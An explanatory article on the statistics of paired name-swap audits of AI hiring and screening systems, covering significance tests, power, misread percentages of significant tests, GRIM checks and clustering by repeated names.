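# Statistical power and significance testing in paired name-swap audits of AI systems

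## What a name-swap audit is and what its tests report

In a name-swap audit, an auditor gives a system copies of a document that differ only in a name, and checks whether the system's decisions change. The name signals race, gender or another trait. The document may be a résumé, a loan file or a patient's case notes. Because nothing else varies, a system that consistently favours one group's names gives evidence that it treats the groups differently. Any system will produce a few uneven results by chance, so auditors usually run a significance test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Many run dozens of these tests, one for each model or occupation, and publish the share that were significant.

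### From job ads to language models

Name-swap audits grew out of paired tests with people, in which two trained testers of different races, with matched credentials, visit the same landlord or employer and researchers compare how each one fares. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran the first national paired-testing study of housing discrimination in 1977, in 40 metropolitan areas, according to the National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination*. Critics objected that two people never match completely. One tester may be taller or have a different accent, and with only a few testers, the effects of such differences can be mistaken for discrimination.

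The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used invented résumés instead of live applicants in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago, and counted the calls and e-mails inviting an applicant to interview. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to choose first names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped the names that most people did not associate with the expected race. The White-sounding names included Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, and the Black-sounding names included Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones.

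Most job ads received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and a random draw decided which one of each kind carried a Black name. No employer received the same résumé under two names, because a duplicate would have revealed the experiment. But each résumé went to some employers under a White name and to others under a Black name, so the differences between résumés evened out over thousands of applications.

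Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The difference is 3.20 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White names. Counted by job ad, 1,166 employers treated the two groups equally, 1,103 of them by calling nobody. Another 111 favoured White applicants and 46 favoured Black applicants. The evidence of unequal treatment comes from these 157 ads and how they split between the two groups.

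The design is cleaner and much cheaper with an AI system. An auditor can submit the same résumé twice, in separate sessions, and the system has no record of the first copy when it processes the second. The output depends on the system. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) instructed 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, on whether a candidate should get a phone screen. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had models score a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide on opioid treatment, with race and sex stated in some runs and only implied by the name in others. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had five models judge the same applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates. Other systems retrieve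 documents. In a 2024 University of Washington audit, language models scored résumés against job descriptions, and the researchers looked at whose résumés reached the top tenth. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed that audit.

### Pairs, discordant pairs and the gap

The terms are easiest to explain with yes-or-no decisions. A pair is one document judged twice, once with a name from each of two groups. A pair is discordant if the two versions receive different decisions. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points.

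When both names get a yes, or both get a no, the pair adds the same amount to each group's rate and doesn't affect the gap between them. The gap therefore equals the number of discordant pairs that favour one group, minus the number that favour the other, divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in their study, Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs. Only the White name got a yes in 953 of them, and only the Black name did in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

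An audit can find many discordant pairs but only a small gap. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803 discordant pairs in the same audit, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring White names and 1,421 favouring Black names. The gap was 0.16 points in favour of Black names. Researchers who worked with human testers used two measures to deal with this issue. Gross adverse treatment is the proportion of pairs in which the White tester fares better. Net adverse treatment subtracts the pairs that go the other way. By the gross measure, GPT-oss-120b looks worse for Black applicants than GPT-3.5-turbo, at 5.8% of pairs against 4.0%. By the net measure, which is the gap, GPT-3.5-turbo looks worse. The National Academies treat the net figure as the main estimate and the gross figure as a useful supplement when there are many disparities in both directions, as there are here.

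### What one test reports

Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs through one model for one occupation. In 188 pairs, the two names get the same decision. In the other 12, the decision favours the White name 9 times and the Black name 3 times. The gap between the names is 6/200, or 3 percentage points. The auditor needs to know whether chance could have produced it.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the group a name signals makes no difference to the rate of favourable decisions. If that is true, each discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the probability that 12 fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 3, in either direction. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out the exact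 version used here. Twelve coins can fall in 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences. Of these, 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 contain three heads or fewer, and another 299 contain three tails or fewer:

p = 2 × 299 / 4,096 = 0.146

The significance threshold is the p-value below which the auditor calls a result significant. It is usually 0.05, and the auditor should set it before seeing any data. At that threshold, the auditor reports the 9 to 3 split as "no significant difference". A 10 to 2 split would have given a p-value of 2 × 79 / 4,096 = 0.039, and the auditor would have reported a significant preference for White names.

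One reversed pair separates those two verdicts. If the system had to choose between the two names, that is a single answer. If it judged each name separately, two of its 400 yes-or-no decisions have to change, and one alone is not enough:

| Split of discordant pairs | What changed from 9–3 | Gap (points) | Exact p | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–3 | nothing | 3.0 | 0.146 | not significant |
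| 10–3 | one decision | 3.5 | 0.092 | not significant |
| 9–2 | one decision | 3.5 | 0.065 | not significant |
| 10–2 | two decisions | 4.0 | 0.039 | significant |

The estimated gap moves from 3 points to 4, which few people would regard as a different finding, but the verdict changes. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) give a starker example in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The observed difference between groups is exactly the same in two trials, but one trial is twice as precise as the other, and the p-values are 0.003 and 0.13. A reader who looks only at whether each p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly think the trials conflict.

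Trained researchers make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals read such results. In two of the studies, published researchers read research summaries that differed only in the p-value, and they described the same observed data differently depending on whether the p-value had crossed the threshold.

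A p-value of 0.039 means that an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven 3.9% of the time. Another common error is to read it as a 3.9% chance that the null hypothesis is true, that is, that the model is even-handed. The calculation already assumes that the null hypothesis is true. As Greenland and colleagues stress, it also assumes that everything else in the statistical model holds. For a name-swap audit, this means that the pairs are independent of one another and that nobody picked this test for publication because of its result. A small p-value can come from a failure of any of these assumptions.

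A test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when no gap exists. With a significance threshold of 0.05, this happens in no more than one in twenty of the tests where no gap exists, over the long run. The other error is missing a gap that does exist. A test's power is the probability that it avoids this error by giving a significant result when there is a gap of a stated size.

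An audit's power, its chance of detecting a real bias, can be surprisingly low. Suppose a model favours the White name in three out of four discordant pairs, and an audit finds 12 discordant pairs. The most likely split is 9 to 3, which is not significant. Significance requires at least 10 to 2, which happens about 39% of the time. If two auditors each ran this audit on the same model and got 12 discordant pairs, nearly half the time one would get a significant result and the other would not. Even at 80% power, the conventional target, Greenland and colleagues put the chance of such a disagreement at about one in three.

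### Calls, pairs and tests

Audits tend to report large numbers that count different things. A call is one request to the model. Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, so their race audit needed 48,048 calls per model to make 24,024 pairs. Each model's pairs went into a single race test. Across all 14 models, the race audit used 672,672 calls for 14 tests. Their gender audit used 96,096 calls per model to make 48,048 pairs. The number of calls per model in the race audit therefore equals the number of pairs per model in the gender audit, which makes the figure 48,048 easy to misquote.

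The number of calls per pair varies from audit to audit. An auditor may use more than two by repeating every prompt several times, because models do not always give the same answer. Ranking tasks can need fewer, since one call can cover four candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, and their main analysis consisted of 36 planned comparisons.

The number of calls mostly indicates what the audit cost. People also quote it to describe an audit's size. Young and Matthews, surveying earlier name-based audits, describe one by its 750,000 prompts and another by its 14.8 million. The precision of any single comparison depends on how many pairs it uses, how many of them are discordant, and whether they are independent, so it can't be worked out from the prompt count alone. Even an audit with a million calls can consist of small tests if the auditor splits the data into enough subgroups.

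An auditor can summarise the results as the share of significant tests, which is the number of significant tests divided by the number run. For the race results of Gao and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.05, the share is 10 out of 14, or 71%. That figure combines one model that favours White names by 2.12 points with nine that favour Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points.

The original callback experiment can also yield a percentage of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan report separate results for three groups that together include every résumé in the study: women applying for administrative jobs (p = 0.0003), women applying for sales jobs (p = 0.35) and men (p = 0.051). Only the first result is significant, so the share of significant tests is 33%. Yet the gap across all the résumés is 3.20 points (p < 0.0001), and the economists could not statistically distinguish the gaps in different occupations.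 A reader who saw only the 33% might well conclude that most of these employers had no preference between the names.

A high percentage of significant tests can come from a small preference. The University of Washington audit found that résumés with White names were significantly preferred in 85.1% of tests. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as an 85.1% chance that White candidates will rank above equally qualified Black ones, but it is the proportion of tests that found a significant preference. A test with enough pairs will be significant even when the White candidate ranks higher only slightly more than half the time.

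## Finding out what a published percentage counts

The 85.1% comes from Wilson and Caliskan's (2024) *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They ran 27 significance tests for race and 27 for gender on three language models, and 11.1% of the gender tests significantly favoured female-associated names. Universities, journalists and lawyers have since repeated both percentages, mostly as statements about how often a model picks a White or a female applicant.

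The paper is worth examining in detail because Wilson and Caliskan published much of their working, including every first name they used and the results of several alternative designs. Its findings are now dated, since all three models were public by early 2024 and newer audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, have found different patterns.

### Where the 27 tests came from

Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The first name came from a list of 80, with 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

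The models were embedding models, which do not make yes-or-no decisions. They turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Search engines use them to find the documents closest to a query. Wilson and Caliskan treated each job description as a query and the résumés as documents, and scored every résumé by its cosine similarity to the job description, a standard measure of how alike two such lists are. They averaged the score over ten wordings of the instruction. To check that the method worked, they removed the names and confirmed that résumés scored higher against job descriptions from their own occupation than against others.

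For each job description they then selected the highest-scoring 10% of the résumés. Reaching that top tenth is the favourable decision in this audit.

Each test covered one model and one occupation. Half the copies in the pool had White names and half had Black names, so an even-handed model should select about as many of each. A chi-square test measures how far the selected résumés depart from an even split. If W of them have White names and B have Black names, the formula is

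χ² = (W − B)² / (W + B)

and the result is significant at the 0.05 threshold when χ² is above 3.84. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for race, and the same again for gender. Wilson and Caliskan describe no correction for running so many. If every model were even-handed, 27 tests would still give one or two significant results on average (27 × 0.05 = 1.35). That hardly matters for a finding based on 23 tests, but it matters more for one based on three.

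The three models were also closely related, although the university's press release credits them to three different companies. E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral are all adaptations of the same base model, Mistral-7B, and Salesforce made SFR-Embedding-Mistral by training E5-Mistral further. Any quirk of the base model could therefore appear in all 27 tests. The models were not hiring products either. Salesforce told GeekWire, a technology news site, that it had released its model for research only, and Contextual AI said that GritLM was not one of its commercial products.

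Averaging over models can also hide differences. GritLM favoured female names in three of its nine tests, those for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. The other two models favoured them in none of their 18 tests, so the published 11.1% does not match the rate for any of the three models.

### How 23 tests became "85% of the time"

The rewording began in the University of Washington's press release for the study, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), which said the models favoured White-associated names "85% of the time" and female-associated names 11% of the time. Most readers will take the 85% as a White applicant's chance of beating an equally qualified Black applicant.

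The two readings imply very different gaps in selection rates. Suppose White names filled 85% of the selected places. The selected résumés are a tenth of an evenly divided pool, so 17% of the White copies and 3% of the Black copies would have been selected, a gap of 14 percentage points. By contrast, a test that selected 564 résumés with White names and 500 with Black names would be statistically significant with selection rates of 10.6% and 9.4%, a gap of only 1.2 points. The headline figure would be 85% whether 23 of the 27 tests came out like this or White names took nearly every place in those 23.

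Wilson and Caliskan's charts show the difference in selection rates for each model and occupation, but the abstract and the press release give only the counts.

Wilson and Caliskan's own later article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, has the same problem. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they correctly state that there were 27 tests, but then write that Black men's names were selected "0% of the time" compared with White men's names. In the original paper, the zero is the number of tests in which Black male names were significantly preferred. It does not mean that no Black man's résumé reached the top tenth. These comparisons used 20 names from each group, so an occupation with 20 résumés had a pool of 800 copies, 80 of which were selected. White male names would be significantly preferred if 49 of those 80 copies had White male names and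 31 had Black male names.

The article also says that men's and women's names "were selected at equal rates" in 37% of cases. Those are the ten gender tests that were not significant, and some of them may have missed a real gap.

Each retelling moved a little further from the tests:

- HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm advising employers, both repeated "85% of the time". So did the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Resume Screening Bias Favors White Male Candidates* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents.
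- GeekWire reported that the models preferred other candidates to Black men nearly 100% of the time. That is true of the tests against White men. Against Black women, Black men lost 18 tests, won four and drew five.
- People of Color in Tech's *AI Resume Screening Tools Biased Against Black Male Names, Study Finds* (2024) has résumés with White male names being "selected 85% of the time". The 85% was for White names of both sexes, and it was not a selection rate.
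- Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, written for young readers, has models preferring male names nearly 90% of the time. The paper's figure is 51.9% of tests. The 90% looks like what remains after subtracting the 11% for women from 100%, which would work only if every test had a winner.

The distinction matters when someone reuses the number. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI. They set its "moderate" bias by running the same retrieval procedure and recommending White candidates as often as the language models had preferred them. For high-status jobs, 83.5% of the recommendations favoured White candidates over Black ones, on average. Participants followed the simulated AI closely, choosing the favoured group up to 90% of the time under its most biased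 settings. A rate like 83.5% is realistic for such a simulation if it counts candidates or head-to-head comparisons. If it counted significant tests, the simulation could greatly exaggerate a small preference.

### Checking that the percentages are possible

A percentage of 27 tests can take only 28 values, from 0/27 to 27/27, spaced 3.7 percentage points apart. A reader with a calculator can therefore check whether a reported figure is possible. Brown and Heathers devised this check in 2017 for averages of whole numbers, but it also works for percentages. They called it GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Scrutiny's *GRIM* guide shows how to run it in the programming language R.

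The table gives the main percentages that Wilson and Caliskan reported, with the number of tests that each one matches in brackets.

| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or Black names | 85.1% (23) | 8.6% (no match) | 6.3% (no match) |
| Male or female names | 51.9% (14) | 11.1% (3) | 37% (10) |
| White male or White female | 18.5% (5) | 25.9% (7) | 55.6% (15) |
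| White female or Black female | 48.1% (13) | 25.9% (7) | 26% (7) |
| Black female or Black male | 66.7% (18) | 14.8% (4) | 18.5% (5) |
| White male or Black male | 100% (27) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Below the first row, every percentage matches a whole number of tests, and each row adds up to 27. In the first row, 85.1% matches 23 tests if the second decimal was dropped instead of rounded, since 23/27 is 85.19%. The other two figures don't match any whole number of tests. 8.6% falls between two tests (7.4%) and three (11.1%), and 6.3% falls between one (3.7%) and two.

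The same percentages appear in several places, so this is not a slip in a single sentence. The Brookings article repeats 8.6% and 6.3% alongside the number 27. The paper also reports that 93.7% of race tests were significant, which is the sum of 85.1% and 8.6%. Wilson and Caliskan's abstract in the conference proceedings has the same 85.1% and 11.1% as the earlier version.

The description of the results suggests a different count. Wilson and Caliskan write that only one model, E5-Mistral, ever preferred Black names, and only for two occupations, miscellaneous managers and secondary school teachers. That makes at most two tests, or 7.4%. For gender, the same calculation matches the reported 11.1%, since one model and three occupations make three tests.

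A failed GRIM check means that a percentage and its stated denominator cannot both be right. It doesn't show which is wrong or how the error arose, and it is not evidence of misconduct. The paper links to its code, and a list of the 27 individual results would resolve the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters little here, because at most four tests are in doubt and White names were clearly favored in most of the others.

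The check is most useful for small denominators. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place between 0 and 100, and only 28 of them can result from 27 tests, so a wrong figure has less than a 3% chance of passing. With 1,000 tests or more, every such percentage passes.

### The tests were different sizes

Counting tests gives each one the same weight, but some of these tests were much larger than others. Each résumé appeared under 80 names, so an occupation with 20 résumés had a pool of 1,600 copies, and the top tenth was 160 copies. For an occupation with 133 résumés, the top tenth was 1,064.

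At 160 selected résumés, the smallest significant majority is 93 to 67, or about 58% to 42%. At 1,064, it is 564 to 500, or 53% to 47%. A model that selected White names 55% of the time in both occupations would therefore add one test to the White-preferring count, from the larger occupation, and one to the "no significant difference" count, from the smaller. A later section explains why the share of significant tests changes with sample size.

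These figures assume that a test used the selections for a single job description. Wilson and Caliskan do not make clear whether it did. In one passage they give 160 as the minimum number of résumés selected for each job description, and in another as the minimum for each bias test. There were 571 job descriptions, or about 63 per occupation, and they may have pooled the selections for all of them into one test. Pooling would make the tests far more sensitive:

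| Selections in one test | Total selected | Smallest significant White majority | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job description, 20 résumés | 160 | 58.1% | 3.3 points |
| One job description, 133 résumés | 1,064 | 53.0% | 1.2 points |
| 63 job descriptions, 20 résumés | 10,080 | 51.0% | 0.4 points |
| 63 job descriptions, 133 résumés | 67,032 | 50.4% | 0.15 points |

If a model gave White names exactly 52% of the places in every occupation, the auditor would report that 0% of the tests were significant without pooling and 100% with pooling.

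Pooling the 63 jobs would not supply 63 times as much evidence, either. The same résumés under the same names would compete for every job, and a copy that scores well for one accounting job will probably score well for the next. The chi-square test assumes that selections are independent, but these are not. The next section deals with this problem.

The same caution applies to the study's overall size. The university's release reports more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions. The Brookings article reports nearly 40,000 résumé-job combinations for each model, and multiplying that by 80 names gives nearly 3.2 million. All of these comparisons come from 554 résumés and 80 first names.

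### How the count changed with the design

Wilson and Caliskan chose White first names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones in Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. They did this to be realistic, because about 5.5 times as many Americans identify as White alone as identify as Black alone, so a real pile of résumés would contain more of the common White names. But the two sets of names then differed in familiarity as well as race, so they repeated the race tests with 40 other White names, such as Spencer, Randall, Danielle and Melinda, that were about as frequent as the Black ones.

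Wilson and Caliskan also ran a version in which each résumé contained only a name and a job title. The result reversed in that version, with Black names preferred in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in six.

| Version of the race audit | White names preferred | Black names preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full résumés, White names more frequent | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
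| Full résumés, names equally frequent | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

An auditor could defend either set of names. Common White names belong in an audit of what happens to typical Black and White applicants, because a system that rewards familiar names will harm Black applicants whatever the mechanism. An audit of whether the model reacts to race itself should use equally familiar names. Results from the first set support a claim about outcomes for applicants with names like these, but not the claim that the models preferred White names because they were White. Results from the second set are evidence against that explanation.

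The matching was rough, though. Wilson and Caliskan counted how often each first name appeared in the text, whatever it referred to. "May" appears about 281 million times, presumably because it is also a month and a common verb, but "May Williams" appears only 4,494 times. "Virginia", one of the matched names, is also a state. The new list also has several names that suggest an older applicant, such as Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, so it may have changed the White applicants' apparent age as well as the frequency of their names. The reversal shows that the count depends heavily on the choice of names, but it does not establish that name frequency caused the reversal.

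A percentage of significant tests that combines both directions can rise while the preference for one group becomes less consistent. Wilson and Caliskan concluded from the short résumés that less content means more bias. With those résumés, the share of race tests that were significant rose from 93.7% to 96.2%, and the gaps widened. But the share favouring White names fell from 85.1% to 62.9%, and the share favouring Black names rose to a third. In the gender tests, 14 favoured male names with each kind of résumé, while the number favouring female names rose from three to nine with the short ones.

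The choice of outcome mattered too. In an appendix, Wilson and Caliskan compared similarity scores instead of the make-up of the top tenth. White names scored significantly higher in three occupations (chief executives, marketing and sales managers, and designers), and Black names scored significantly higher for miscellaneous managers. Even if all three models agreed in those three occupations, only nine of 27 tests would favour White names, compared with 23 for the top tenth. Employers care more about who makes the shortlist than about average scores, but a reader who saw only the score comparison would have seen much less evidence of bias from the same models, résumés and names.

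### The comparison between White and Black men

White male names were significantly preferred to Black male names in all 27 tests, in every occupation and with every model. These tests used 40 names instead of 80, so each had about half as many selected résumés as the main race tests and needed a more lopsided result to reach significance. Chance cannot plausibly explain 27 results in the same direction, even allowing for the overlap between the tests. The similarity scores give limited support to the same finding, since White men's scores were significantly higher than Black men's in four occupations and significantly lower in none.

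This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the models treated the two lists of names differently, but it is harder to tell whether race was the reason. The White male names were more frequent, and Wilson and Caliskan report the equal-frequency test only for men and women together. The 20 Black male names also include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may signal religion or national origin as well as race.

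Splitting the groups by both race and gender was worthwhile, because it showed a pattern that the combined results hid. Male names won 14 tests and female names three when the races were combined, but female names won seven tests to five among White names and 18 to four among Black names. The counts alone cannot explain this reversal, because each comparison had its own pool and its own top tenth, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Readers would need the size of the gap in each test to see what happened.

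### Questions to ask about any such percentage

Most published summaries of an audit leave out some of what a reader needs to interpret the percentage. These questions should recover it:

1. What is it a percentage of? It may be applicants, pairs, head-to-head comparisons or significance tests. Only the first three can describe how often something happens to an applicant.
2. How many tests were there, and does the percentage correspond to a whole number of them?
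3. How many tests went the other way, and how many were not significant? An 11% share for one group does not imply 89% for the other.
4. How large was the gap in each test, in percentage points?
5. How many observations were in the smallest test and the largest, and what is the smallest gap that each could have called significant?
6. How many different models, names and documents were there, and do the models share a base model?
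7. Did one model or one occupation produce most of the results in either direction?
8. What threshold did the auditor use, and was there a correction for the number of tests?
9. Did the auditor try other names, document lengths or outcomes, and what was the percentage then?

An auditor can answer nearly all of these questions by publishing a table with one row per test, giving the model, the occupation, the number of résumés from each group in the pool, the number selected from each group, and the p-value. For the race results of Wilson and Caliskan, that table would have 27 rows and fit on one page.

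## Deciding what counts as an independent observation

Significance tests assume independent observations, but Wilson and Caliskan's three million comparisons reused the same 80 first names. If a model responds well to "Emily" on one résumé, it will probably do so on others, so the thousandth call with that name adds little information to the first few hundred. Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting such repeats as independent evidence. Observations that share a name, a résumé or a job posting form a cluster.

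### How much a repeated name is worth

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. For clusters of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of calls in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the within-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the number of independent calls that would be equally informative.

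Take 20 names with 1,000 calls each and a correlation of 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the 20,000 calls are worth 20,000 / 10.99, or about 1,820 independent ones. Further calls with the same names barely help:

| Names | Calls per name | Total calls | Design effect | Equivalent independent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.99 | 1,005 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10.99 | 1,820 |
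| 20 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 500.99 | 1,996 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.99 | 10,050 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.09 | 18,349 |

With 20 names and this correlation, no number of calls can be worth more than 20 / 0.01 = 2,000.

If about half of the model's answers are yes, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the yes-rates of different names within the same group have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For example, one White name might get a yes 45% of the time and another 55%.

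Suppose ten of the 20 names are White and ten are Black, and the auditor finds a gap of 2 points. Treating all 20,000 calls as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.71 points and a p-value of 0.005. Allowing for the clustering of calls by name raises the standard error to 2.34 points and the p-value to 0.39. If the two groups had the same average rate and only the individual names differed, the test that treats calls as independent would still give a significant result about 55% of the time.

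### Names as a sample

Psychologists faced this problem in experiments on words. In a typical experiment, many people respond to a short list of nouns and a short list of verbs, and the researcher wants to generalize to all nouns and verbs. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that researchers were treating the people as a sample but the words as if they were the whole language. A significant result might then mean only that these particular nouns were easier than these particular verbs. Coleman had made a similar argument in 1964. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, later simulated such experiments and found that tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives, similar to the example above, where the rate was 55% instead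 of 5%.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied the argument to research more like name-swap audits. One of their examples was research on implicit attitudes, in which participants see photographs of particular Black and White people. The photographs are a sample of the faces the researcher could have used, just as Lakisha and Jamal are a sample of possible names. Their solution was a mixed model, a regression that treats both the participants and the photographs as samples.

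Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as draws from a larger, unseen population, and recommends clustered standard errors for related questions instead of naive ones, which assume every question is independent. On real models, the clustered error for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, was 3.05 times the naive one. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 3.5 for MGSM, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Because the ratio varies this much between tests, auditors need to measure the correlation in their own data instead of borrowing a figure.

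*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats both the items and the prompt wording as samples, but keeps the model and its settings fixed because researchers choose those deliberately. In its safety and political-ideology applications, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The naive confidence intervals also became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they kept narrowing while the error from using one wording or one AI judge stayed the same.

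In the safety data, however, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8%. On a multiple-choice test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which source of variance matters before spending the budget. In a name-swap audit, the pilot should measure the gap between names, because a wording that raises the rate of yes answers equally for all names does not change that gap.

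### Choosing what to generalise over

An auditor has to decide which of these sources to treat as samples, and the answer depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, separate a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs wider error bars, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The same choice arises for each ingredient of an audit:

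| Source of variation | Treat as a sample when the claim is about | Treat as fixed when the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Names | how the system treats a group | these particular names |
| Résumés | applicants for a kind of job | one employer's existing file of applicants |
| Job postings | an occupation or a labour market | a single vacancy |
| Prompt wordings | a model that many firms will prompt differently | a product with a built-in prompt |

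Names belong in the first column in almost every audit, because people commission audits to learn about more than a set of 20 names. Prompt wording is the most likely to move to a different column, because an employer auditing a finished product has no interest in prompts the product never uses.

Names and résumés also affect the gap differently. In a paired design, each résumé appears under names from both groups, so its general strength cancels out. Only differences in the gap from one résumé to another remain. A name belongs to one group, and its peculiarities don't cancel. With equal numbers of names in each group, the variance of the gap is roughly

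2 × (variance between names) / (names per group) + (variance of the gap between résumés) / (résumés) + 2 × (variance of a single decision) / (calls per group)

Suppose the earlier audit used 50 résumés, and the true gap varied between them with a standard deviation of 4 points. The three terms are then 5.0, 0.32 and 0.5, in squared percentage points, and the standard error is 2.41 points. Doubling the number of calls reduces the standard error to 2.36, while doubling the number of names without adding calls reduces it to 1.82.

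### What a p-value means at temperature zero

A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeating a prompt gives the same or nearly the same answer. Gao and colleagues ran all 14 of their models at temperature zero.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the gap for a given set of documents involves no chance, and an auditor who cares only about those documents can report it without a p-value. A p-value is still meaningful when the names and résumés are a sample. It measures how often an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven if the auditor had drawn other names and résumés from the same sources.

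Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's repeated answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the selection of questions. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52, and neither changes its answers when asked again. The 2-point lead is still weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily have reversed it.

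Entering temperature-zero repeats as new pairs lowers the p-value without adding any information. In the first section's example, the discordant pairs split 9 to 3, with a p-value of 0.146. If the auditor runs the same 200 pairs again at temperature zero and adds the results, the split becomes 18 to 6 and the p-value falls to 0.023. A third run makes it 27 to 9, with a p-value of 0.004.

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, because the hardware and software that serve it can introduce small differences. Messing cites measurements at this setting in which accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. An auditor should check for this variation by sending some prompts twice.

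Lowering the temperature also changes what the audit measures. Suppose a model would say yes to a résumé 90% of the time under a White name and 70% under a Black name. At temperature zero, both names always get a yes, and the 20-point difference disappears. If the probabilities were 52% and 48%, temperature zero would turn a 4-point difference into a 100-point one, because only the White name would get a yes. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can turn variation between repeats, which averaging removes, into variation between questions, which remains after the repeats are averaged. The sensible setting is the deployed system's temperature.

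When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, some repetition is worthwhile. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies an argument from Judd and colleagues to language models, pointing out that with only one answer per prompt, random variation can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. In a hypothetical example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting six cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang compared many pairs of real models and found that prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, was usually larger than the variation between questions, so averaging several answers often made the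 comparison much more precise. Auditors should average the repeats into one figure for each combination of document and name before any further analysis.

### Averaging before testing

The simplest remedy for clustering is to give each name one observation:

1. Calculate the yes-rate for each name over all its calls.
2. Compare the ten White rates with the ten Black rates, using a t-test or a permutation test.
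3. Report the number of names as the sample size.

If the audit always pairs each name with the same counterpart, such as Emily with Lakisha, the auditor should calculate one gap for each pair of names and test whether the average gap differs from zero. For a claim about résumés, the auditor should calculate one gap per résumé and run the same test.

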